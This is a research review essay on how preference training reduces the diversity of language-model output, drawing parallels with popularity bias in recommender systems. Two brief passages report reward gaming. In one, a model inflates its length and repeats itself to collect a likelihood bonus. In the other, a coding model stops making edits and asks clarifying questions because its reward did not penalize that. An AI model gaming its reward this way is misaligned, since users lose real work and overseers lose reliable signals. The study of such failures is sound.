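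Length is another possible confound. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that the average log-probability per token rises with response length, at least for written-out reasoning, so raters who prefer long answers could appear to prefer typical ones. Verbosity correlated with helpfulness at 0.26 in HelpSteer, but only at 0.06 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024). Zhang and colleagues also tested HelpSteer2 and three other datasets, and found that base models assigned the higher likelihood to the preferred response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But this second test did not control for correctness, and in one of the four datasets GPT-4, not people, judged the responses.

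Evidence from fiction suggests the opposite. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) scored story passages with a reward model trained on experts' preferences. Passages that language models found harder to predict scored slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for models' continuations. In about a third of cases, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprise. The correlations are tiny, and the scores came from a reward model rather than directly from experts, but there is no evidence here of a positive $\alpha$. Its value may depend on whether contractors are rating helpful answers or writers are judging stories.

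In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to separate predictability from quality by making pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but they couldn't do it reliably. Sampling at a temperature of 1.3 made stories less predictable but also made some incoherent, including one that contradicted itself about whether a river existed. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a test that didn't control for coherence would have counted these choices as typicality bias.

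In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. Post-training made the models' own stories 7% to 25% less surprising per token to a base model from the other family, but it barely changed how the models judged stories. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as one percentage point. The data rule out a rise of more than about five points, even for pairs that differed widely. If training on preference data produced a general liking for familiar text, the DPO models should have shown it. The result weakens the typicality account but doesn't refute it, because a model's choice between two stories is not the same as the reward implied by its training.

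Even without raters, a bias toward familiar text can come from the language model that a reward model is usually built from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after separating the reward models by their training data.

The effect of rewarding likely text is clearer than how much raters reward it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that added a bonus for text to which the reference model assigned high probability, on top of a reward for following instructions. Average response length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to collect the bonus by repeating itself. The bonus was much cruder than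 a rater's mild preference, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much damage, if any, ordinary preference optimization would do.

### Popularity in a click log

Clicks favour popular items for different reasons. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, stress that click data are observational, because the system chose what each user saw. A user has to see an item before clicking on it:

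$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{seen}).$$

Exposure bias comes from the first factor. A song that a service never shows gets no clicks. In the example of the two new songs, listeners liked both equally, but the home page showed only one.

Position bias affects both factors. Users look at the top of a list more often, and *AutoDebias* (2021) points out that their trust in the system can also change how they judge the items there. *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (2023) cites experiments on a digital library and a reference manager in which an item's rank was closely related to whether users clicked on it. Conformity bias affects the second factor. People go along with ratings or public opinion they can see, so a click may reflect agreement with the crowd instead of the user's own taste.

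A rater sees both responses, so exposure matters only when developers sample the responses to be compared. Wang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from a single model, excluding the least likely tokens. Even without that exclusion, an answer that the model gives 1% of the time would appear among four samples only about 4% of the time.

Position bias is easier to handle with two responses than with a long list, because developers can show each pair in both orders and average the judgments. This matters when the judge is a model. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked OLMo 2 which of two stories was more creative, swapping their order changed the probability of it choosing a given story by an average of 0.15 in the base model and 0.37 in the final model.

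Raters should also conform less if they can't see one another's scores. But Wang and colleagues' raters took a training course, passed a test and followed written guidelines with annotated examples. Such preparation makes ratings more consistent, and may also make raters' tastes more alike than the public's.

Familiarity is harder to correct for than exposure. A service that records what it showed can divide clicks by showings, but no one has a record of how often a rater has read a phrase before. Skobelev and colleagues note that the bias persists as preference data grow, so collecting more comparisons does not help either. Recommenders have the same problem if the mere-exposure effect applies to them. A listener who has heard a hit fifty times may have come to like it, and dividing clicks by showings does not remove that preference from the data.

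### Elias and the lighthouse

Some words that language models use often are not familiar from human writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for a story, 5,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% of them and the name "Elias" in 27%.

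Hamilton and Mimno then searched for the words in human fiction and in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four model families.

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |

This is hard to reconcile with the typicality account, which predicts a drift towards text that the base model assigns high probability. A base model might still assign the name a high probability when an assistant is asked for a story, but Hamilton and Mimno did not test a base model. The post-training data are a more likely source, though only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in them (about 4%) contained any of the 11 words, which can't by itself explain why those words dominate the output.

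The share of lighthouse stories was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for the final reinforcement learning stage. The increase at DPO could mean that judges favoured these stories, or that the models that wrote both responses in each pair already tended to produce them. We can't tell which without the share among the rejected responses, which Hamilton and Mimno didn't count. They suspect another cause, which they didn't test. Many of the other stories contained copyrighted characters or adult content, and a model that learns to avoid both may write about a harmless lighthouse keeper instead.

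Narrow data can reduce variety without any preference training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that the more SFT examples they used, the less varied their models' outputs became. Models that fitted the SFT data more closely were also less diverse. They attribute this to models learning from SFT data that cover a narrower range of meanings than the pretraining data. Skobelev and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because SFT on answers from real survey respondents moved their models closer to human variety.

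*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined names in 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, the chance that two characters shared a name was 7.3% on average, the same as if names were drawn from about 14 equally common ones. The paper describes Hamilton and Mimno's work as tracing the Elias pattern from the output back to its source documents, which is a stronger claim than Hamilton and Mimno make. Its results suggest that the problem goes beyond a few memorized names. When the models were given a list of banned names, they concentrated on new ones, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. Deleting the 3,053 stories from Olmo 3's training data might therefore remove Elias without making its characters' names any more varied.

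## One model for all users, compared with a ranking for each user

A recommender's log records who watched what, so the system can learn that one subscriber loves horror films and another can't stand them. Developers who fit a reward model usually pool the comparisons without the raters' identities. Differences in taste between raters then look like inconsistency about how good a response is, and the trained model answers a given prompt from the same distribution for every user. For that prompt, individual and aggregate diversity can't diverge as they did in the retail trial.

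A separate ranking for each user doesn't guarantee that the ranking suits them. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), some of them at Amazon Music, compare the popularity of each user's recommendations with the popularity of what that user chose before. A listener with obscure tastes may get too many hits while another gets too few, even if the average popularity across users is right. Their correction therefore recommends more popular items to some users and less popular items to others, which a model can't do if it gives everyone the same distribution of answers.

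### Pooled raters as voters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the main example. They prove that when raters differ in such ways, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. For $n$ responses, it is the average chance that a response beats one of the others:

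$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \text{ beats } y').$$

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any response any score.

Suppose people ask for a short wedding poem, and the candidates are a funny one, a tender one and a solemn one. Sixty percent of the raters rank them funny, tender, solemn, and the other 40 percent rank them tender, solemn, funny.

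| Poem | Beats funny | Beats tender | Beats solemn | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tender | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Solemn | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures gives the tender poem a reward about 0.3 higher than the funny one, although 60% of raters prefer the funny one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the optimal model writes the tender poem about 95% of the time and the funny one about 5%, which gives an effective number of 1.1. A recommender that can tell the two groups apart gives each user their favourite, so the effective number across users is 1.9.

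Pooling is therefore not the same as majority rule. Neither group ranks the tender poem last, so one could defend it as a compromise, but it wins only because the raters' comparisons included the solemn poem, which the optimal model almost never writes. If raters had compared only the tender and funny poems, the funny poem would have won and made up 98% of the answers.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the larger group pretended to prefer the solemn poem to the tender one, the counts would be 60% for funny, 50% for solemn and 40% for tender, and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count.

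Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from a mention and the other 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but the mention loses 80% of its comparisons. A system that predicts numerical ratings by least squares would learn the average instead. A recommender can do better than either by showing the grant to the students who need it.

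Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from pooled comparisons alone. The ranking agrees with the average if, roughly, disagreement is distributed the same way for every response. They also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the average is not always the better target.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tested for hidden context, meaning information that affects raters' judgments but isn't available to the reward model. It used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response, then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the response itself. The share was 89% for the helpfulness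 data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. Developers can therefore detect from a low share that raters are using different standards, even without knowing which standard each rater used.

### When raters disagree

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well one reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters.

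| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Once the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss. With larger majorities it did worse than a coin toss, because it applied the majority's taste to people who often wanted the opposite.

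Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result, which sets a minimum on how much a group loses when it gets a model trained on a single reward instead of one trained for that group alone. The minimum is higher for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences. A better reward model can't remove all of this loss, because some is inevitable whenever one model serves people who want incompatible things.

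The proposed remedy sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to score better with whichever group it currently serves worst. With the 10 to 1 data, the model trained with ordinary RLHF beat the model before RLHF in 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's standards. The new method raised this to 60% and slightly raised the majority's figure too. However, everyone still gets the same model. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short positive review satisfied both. But in the earlier wedding example, no single poem is both groups' favourite.

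Simulated raters disagree in the ways their instructions specify, so evidence from people matters more. Most preference datasets have too few raters per comparison to provide this evidence. In Infinity-Chat, the dataset from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people judged each example. The dataset has 18,750 ratings of single responses on a scale of 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons between pairs. Raters often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their votes were split almost evenly among the options.

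Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with three kinds of score: those from six reward models, those from four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models' estimates of how likely each response was. All three tracked human ratings less well when raters disagreed or when they considered the responses about equally good.

Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect reward model. Responses of similar quality leave only small differences to predict, and an average of 25 conflicting ratings is less precise than an average of 25 similar ones. But mistakes on these responses matter for diversity, because these are the cases where the model should keep producing several answers. Training magnifies even a small error in the reward.

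Raters can reveal a disagreement only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests, with the responses selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers sampled sets of four responses from a language model, as developers do to collect comparisons, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. A person who wants a religious message of condolence can't express that preference by choosing among four secular ones. Fitting a separate reward to each rater would not help, because the data would not record that preference.

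### Switching to another provider

A shopper who is tired of one store's suggestions can try another store, which has different stock and data from different customers. A chatbot user can also switch, but the new model may give much the same answers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next applicant on a list with the same errors, whereas if they rank independently, it assesses the remaining applicants afresh. Under two conditions on the rankings, they prove that the algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other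 does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

This harm depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two users who ask for a metaphor about time don't compete unless they need original answers, for instance because both are naming a company. Later work gives less reason for concern, even about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper bound on the loss in one such market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that some objections to monoculture have force but that none is decisive against it in general.

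Whether separately developed language models form a monoculture depends partly on how much we should expect them to agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such tests don't account for how hard each question is. Suppose two independent models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, the models will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right. They will then both be right or both be wrong on 76% of the questions, although neither has influenced the other.

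When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the unexplained agreement among 72 models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails the same questions because of a shared blind spot, the method classifies those questions as hard and detects no unexplained agreement. The researchers found hardly any unexplained agreement among OpenAI's models until they added other companies' models to the data. They conclude that their results can't distinguish independent models from a monoculture whose shared errors are counted as difficulty.

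Open-ended requests give clearer evidence because they have no correct answer that every model could give. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, asked 102 people and seven models from different companies for unusual uses of objects such as a fork. The average embedding distance between two people's answers was 0.74, compared with 0.46 between two models' answers. Comparing only one-word answers, which removes most differences in style, narrowed the gap but did not close it (0.85 for people and 0.71 for models).

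They also compared five models from Meta's Llama family, using a longer list of objects. The average distance was 0.441 within the family and 0.445 among models from different companies, a difference that is not statistically significant. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from switching. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also old, though newer releases were more predictable in most families in the one-word census from 2026.

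Zhang, Milli and colleagues found the same problem in values. In English, all 21 models they tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their positions covered only 41% of people's preferences. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values produced much better data for learning varied preferences than collecting responses from all 21 models.

Switching chatbots can still add variety if the new model answers in a different format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the responses offering several metaphors for time came from five of their 15 models, and these supplied most of the rarer comparisons. Switching chatbots plausibly restores less variety than switching shops, but this is a conjecture because none of these studies measured how much two shops' recommendations overlap.

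### Personalized models

If chatbots adapted to their users, they should behave more like recommenders. Suppose an unpersonalized model gives one answer 70% of the time and three others 10% each, so the effective number of answers is 1.9, both for one user and for all users together. A personalized version serves four equal groups, giving each its own favourite answer 85% of the time and the other three 5% each. The effective number falls to 1.4 for each user but rises to 4 across all users. This happens only if the groups want different things and the model can distinguish between them.

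In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the narrowing within each user. They tested memory systems, which store notes about a user's past conversations and add the relevant ones to the prompt. They extracted 1,000 preferences from real conversations and, for each one, wrote a request on a related subject that did not call for that preference. For example, a user who once complained about immigration might ask for local news.

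They sampled ten answers to each request from six models, including GPT-6 Sol, and grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user. Memory reduced the entropy of the answers by 34% on average. With memory, all ten answers fell into one group for about 34% of requests, compared with 6% without it. For GPT-6 Sol with the most restrictive memory system, the average entropy fell from the equivalent of 2.8 equally common answers to 1.6.

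Putting the whole conversation history in the prompt did not reduce variety on average, so information about the user is not enough by itself to narrow the answers. The way memory systems select and present that information seems to matter. Tan and colleagues kept only requests that drew varied answers in a preliminary test, so the loss of variety may be smaller for ordinary requests. They also paired each request with only one user's history, so the experiment can't show whether different users' answers became more different from each other.

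The prediction that personalization preserves differences between users rests on theory. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers and language models that repeatedly learn from each other. All the language models converge on one distribution unless they are personalized, in which case each can settle near its own writer's style, so variety between writers persists. It is still a conjecture that real chatbots with memory preserve such differences among millions of users.

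Personalization also requires finding out what a new user wants, and training can make a model do this the same way for everyone. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask simulated users five questions about how they like problems explained. The reward depended on how well the final response suited the individual user. On one medical problem, the trained model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything those users cared about. On competition mathematics, users' answers never changed its next question.

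The reward was specific to each user, so pooled raters were not the cause. Bose and colleagues blame a reward that came only at the end and did not show which question had helped, so training settled on a sequence of questions that worked tolerably on average. Assuming that every user had the population's average preferences gave better responses on three of the four datasets.

The alternative uses collaborative filtering, a technique from recommender systems. A small statistical model learns which preferences tend to go together, for instance that people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. It then uses each answer to choose the next question. When two simulated users answered a question differently, they received different follow-up questions 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The method's final responses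 also suited users better on all four datasets. Real users may answer less consistently than simulated ones.

Personalized chatbots could also develop a feedback loop. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Those with personalized models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. If people tell a model different things because it is personalized, its next answers will draw on what they told it, much as a recommender retrains on clicks that its own lists prompted. It is unknown whether this would further narrow the answers a person gets over months.

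## Effects on what people write and think of

People who get narrow answers from a chatbot can still write varied text. They can reject its suggestions, edit them or ask for others, just as a shopper can ignore a panel of recommended products. The retail trial measured what customers viewed and bought, not what the panel displayed. The equivalent test for language models is to compare the text people write with a model's help to the text they write without it.

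In the best-known test of this kind, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third had no help, a third could request one three-sentence plot idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Of the writers who could request ideas, 88% asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, which here meant how suitable and publishable a story was.

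Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Before writing, everyone had taken a common creativity test that asked them to name ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, five ideas raised novelty ratings by 10.7% and usefulness ratings by 11.5%, which put them level with high scorers, whose ratings barely changed.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. They describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, but those are percentages of the 8.1-point gap between the most and least typical unaided stories. The average unaided story already scored about 90, so the similarity score rose by less than 1%.

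This result doesn't show whether preference optimization was responsible, because the stories would presumably also have converged if all the writers had taken plots from the same short book. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses part of this problem by comparing ChatGPT with a creativity tool that doesn't use AI, though with only 36 participants. An experiment can isolate the effect of training only by giving both groups language models and varying how those models were trained.

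### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The experiment produced 100 essays in each setting, ten on each of ten topics.

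Writers used the two models similarly, asking for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepting around 70% of them. To compare the essays' content, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped.

| | No model | GPT-3 (base) | InstructGPT (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
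| Average similarity of two essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that are distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more similar to one another than essays written with GPT-3 or without a model. The GPT-3 essays did not differ significantly in similarity from the unaided ones, although with 100 essays per setting the study could have missed a small effect. Both models supplied about a third of the text, so AI assistance in general can't explain why their results differed.

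Padmakumar and He used keystroke records to separate the writers' words from the model's. The writers' own phrases were no more repetitive when they wrote with a model, and their own key points were about as similar to one another with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. The extra similarity came from the text that InstructGPT contributed. Its five suggestions at any point resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

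This is the closest evidence from human writers for the claim that preference optimization reduces diversity, but it doesn't isolate that stage. InstructGPT had also been through SFT, and in Olmo 3 SFT removed more diversity than DPO did. No later experiment with human writers appears to have repeated the comparison between a base model and a tuned one. Researchers could do so by having writers work with each released version of Olmo 3 in turn.

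Padmakumar and He's figures also suggest why people's writing loses less variety than a model's output. Suppose that a model supplies a share $a$ of the points in every essay. If we pick one point at random from each of two essays, the chance that they match is

$$C = a^2 C_{\text{mm}} + 2a(1-a)\,C_{\text{mh}} + (1-a)^2 C_{\text{hh}},$$

where $C_{\text{mm}}$ is the chance of a match between two model points, $C_{\text{hh}}$ between two human points and $C_{\text{mh}}$ between one of each. In the experiment, the model supplied around 40% of the key points in a typical essay, so $a$ is 0.4. Suppose two model points match 20% of the time and all other pairs match 5% of the time. The effective number of points is then 20 for people alone, 5 for the model alone and 13.5 for people using the model. The share $a$ has the same role as the adoption rate in simulations of recommenders, because a narrow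 source affects the total only as far as people use it.

### Varied suggestions, editing and rewards

If the model's repetitiveness is the cause, more varied suggestions should prevent the convergence. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) tested this by changing the source of the plots in Doshi and Hauser's design. They wrote prompts for ten personas with different backgrounds and tastes, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and had GPT-4o generate 30 plots for each persona. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83 out of 100, compared with 91 for plots generated by repeating one of Doshi and Hauser's prompts.

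People who could see these plots wrote stories that were no more alike than unaided ones. The estimated similarity was slightly lower, by 0.49 points with one plot and 0.36 with five, but neither difference was significant. Although there were only 97 stories, the margins of error exclude increases as large as those Doshi and Hauser found. However, Wan and Kalman had no group that received the repetitive plots, so differences between the two experiments' participants or models could also have contributed to the different results.

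The effect also depends on which part of the work people leave to the model. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class and to briefly explain each one. About half of them were not native English speakers. One group worked alone, a second could use metaphors and explanations from GPT-4o, and a third had to invent the metaphors but could use GPT-4o's explanations. The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the others from its group, where lower figures mean more variety.

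| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the model suggested them, but stayed about as varied as before when people invented their own. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. This gap was no longer detectable when the model supplied the ideas, but the change in its size was not statistically significant.

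When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the work of writers who had used AI only for explanations also became more alike. Dong and Yakura conclude that this kind of help preserves ideas but makes style more uniform. This may understate the loss of diversity, because the reason a boring class is like a stalled train, for example, is also an idea, and the model could supply it for this group.

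As in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the model helped the weakest work most. For native speakers, its metaphors raised ratings of novelty and surprise by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. For non-native speakers, they raised these ratings only in about the bottom fifth. AI help is therefore less useful to an editor who wants a few outstanding ideas than to a teacher who wants every student to produce something acceptable.

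Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, rewarded some writers for being different, which neither Doshi and Hauser nor Padmakumar and He did. They ran two trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing a sales pitch for a camera. In each trial, half the participants could chat freely with an AI assistant. Independently of this, half could earn a bonus for originality compared with other participants, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

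Most people who had the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). These drafts were strikingly similar to each other, and the stories often began with someone waking up. The texts became somewhat less alike as people edited the drafts and asked for changes, but on most embedding measures the finished texts were still more alike than those written without the assistant.

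The reward for originality made AI-assisted writing more varied, clearly in the larger trial but not significantly in the smaller one. Participants offered the reward kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. In the formula above, halving the model's share from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the effective number of points from 13.5 to about 18, still below the 20 for people alone. The rewarded participants in Jo and Raghavan's trials also wrote less varied texts than unaided writers, and their texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality. People who knew AI tools better relied on them more and wrote more similar texts.

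### The average across studies

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI to people working without it. In the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), they report that AI raised similarity by an average of a third of a standard deviation ($d = 0.334$). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, there is about a 59% chance that a random AI-assisted piece is more typical of its group than a random unaided piece is of the unaided group. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The effect is small but statistically significant, and publication bias does not explain it.

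The loss of diversity was stronger in tasks with a defined problem than in very open ones, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. One constrained task asked for a toy made with a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts.

The average can't show how much of the effect comes from preference optimization, because it compares people using AI with people working without it. There is also little evidence on whether the effect lasts after people stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks, but they told Dolan (2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*) that this evidence is preliminary. Padmakumar and He's finding that writers' own text did not change suggests a smaller lasting effect,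 though it covers only what people wrote while the model was available.

### Published writing before and after ChatGPT

Experiments last minutes, but millions of people have used chatbots for years. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in real writing. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts, but its most prominent result, that AI reduces the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%, comes from an experiment on only 2,000 of them.

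For that experiment, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had three models polish or rephrase them. A fall of 21% to 50% in variance means the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, fell by 11% to 29%. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and text type in the main results. In the other, Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, and their variance rose by 23%. No writers reviewed the edits, so the experiment measures what happens when people accept every change.

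The content largely survived, judging by the 87% of rewritten texts that had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. With the same embedding model, Wan and Kalman found an average similarity of 0.83 even between stories that different people had written without AI, so a score of 0.95 indicates closely related texts but doesn't mean that 95% of the meaning remained.

The rewriting also shifted texts in particular directions. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer writers' traits from their original texts. On the rewritten versions, the classifiers were less accurate and more often labelled Republicans as Democrats and younger people as older. Someone reading the rewritten texts would therefore get a narrower and distorted impression of the range of people who wrote them.

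The before-and-after comparison used about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance of writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it fell immediately only in the news articles. In the abstracts it was already falling, and the decline became steeper. A rise in the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written predicted later falls in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. AI is a plausible cause, but these data can't rule out that a change in who posts stories or writes papers altered the variance.

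In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later statements used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. The stories by Olmo 3's Think version differed from the base model's in the same way, while Dong and Yakura found the reverse when people invented their own metaphors. The applicants' ideas may have become more similar because many applicants let a model suggest what to write about, but the comparison can't establish this because admissions rules and essay questions can also change between years. College applicants already have a strong incentive to stand out, so rewards for originality would probably not be enough to prevent convergence.

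## Whether model outputs feed back into later training

Some of the text that people write with a chatbot's help will end up in the training data of later models. If this makes those models write more narrowly and people copy them, language models have a feedback loop like a recommender's. A recommender can retrain within hours on clicks that its own lists prompted, while a language model's outputs usually take longer to return to training. They also return by several routes, which differ in how much new material enters along the way.

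### Four routes back into training

Model outputs feed back into later training most directly through preference data, if developers sample the responses for comparison from the current model. New prompts add new subjects and raters add their tastes, but the model writes every answer being compared. An answer that becomes rare in one round is therefore rare in the next round's comparisons, so raters have fewer chances to choose it.

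A second route uses the reactions of ordinary users, which can feed back into language models as quickly as into recommenders. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. For Tab, a model whose code suggestions users can accept or ignore, Cursor reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Users supply plenty of new material through their code and requests, but every edit they react to comes from the latest version of the model.

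Cursor doesn't report whether the models' suggestions became less varied, but Composer did start to avoid risky edits. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this and changed the reward. Without that change, the model would have made far fewer edits.

Demonstrations written by other models are a third way for model outputs to enter later training. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned from the responses of two teacher models. These demonstrations can teach a model to write things it otherwise would not, but they contain only what the teachers tend to write. If the teachers also learned from earlier models, human writing enters only at the start of the chain. Experiments on repeated training usually have each model learn from its own predecessor, so they are weak evidence about chains of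 different models.

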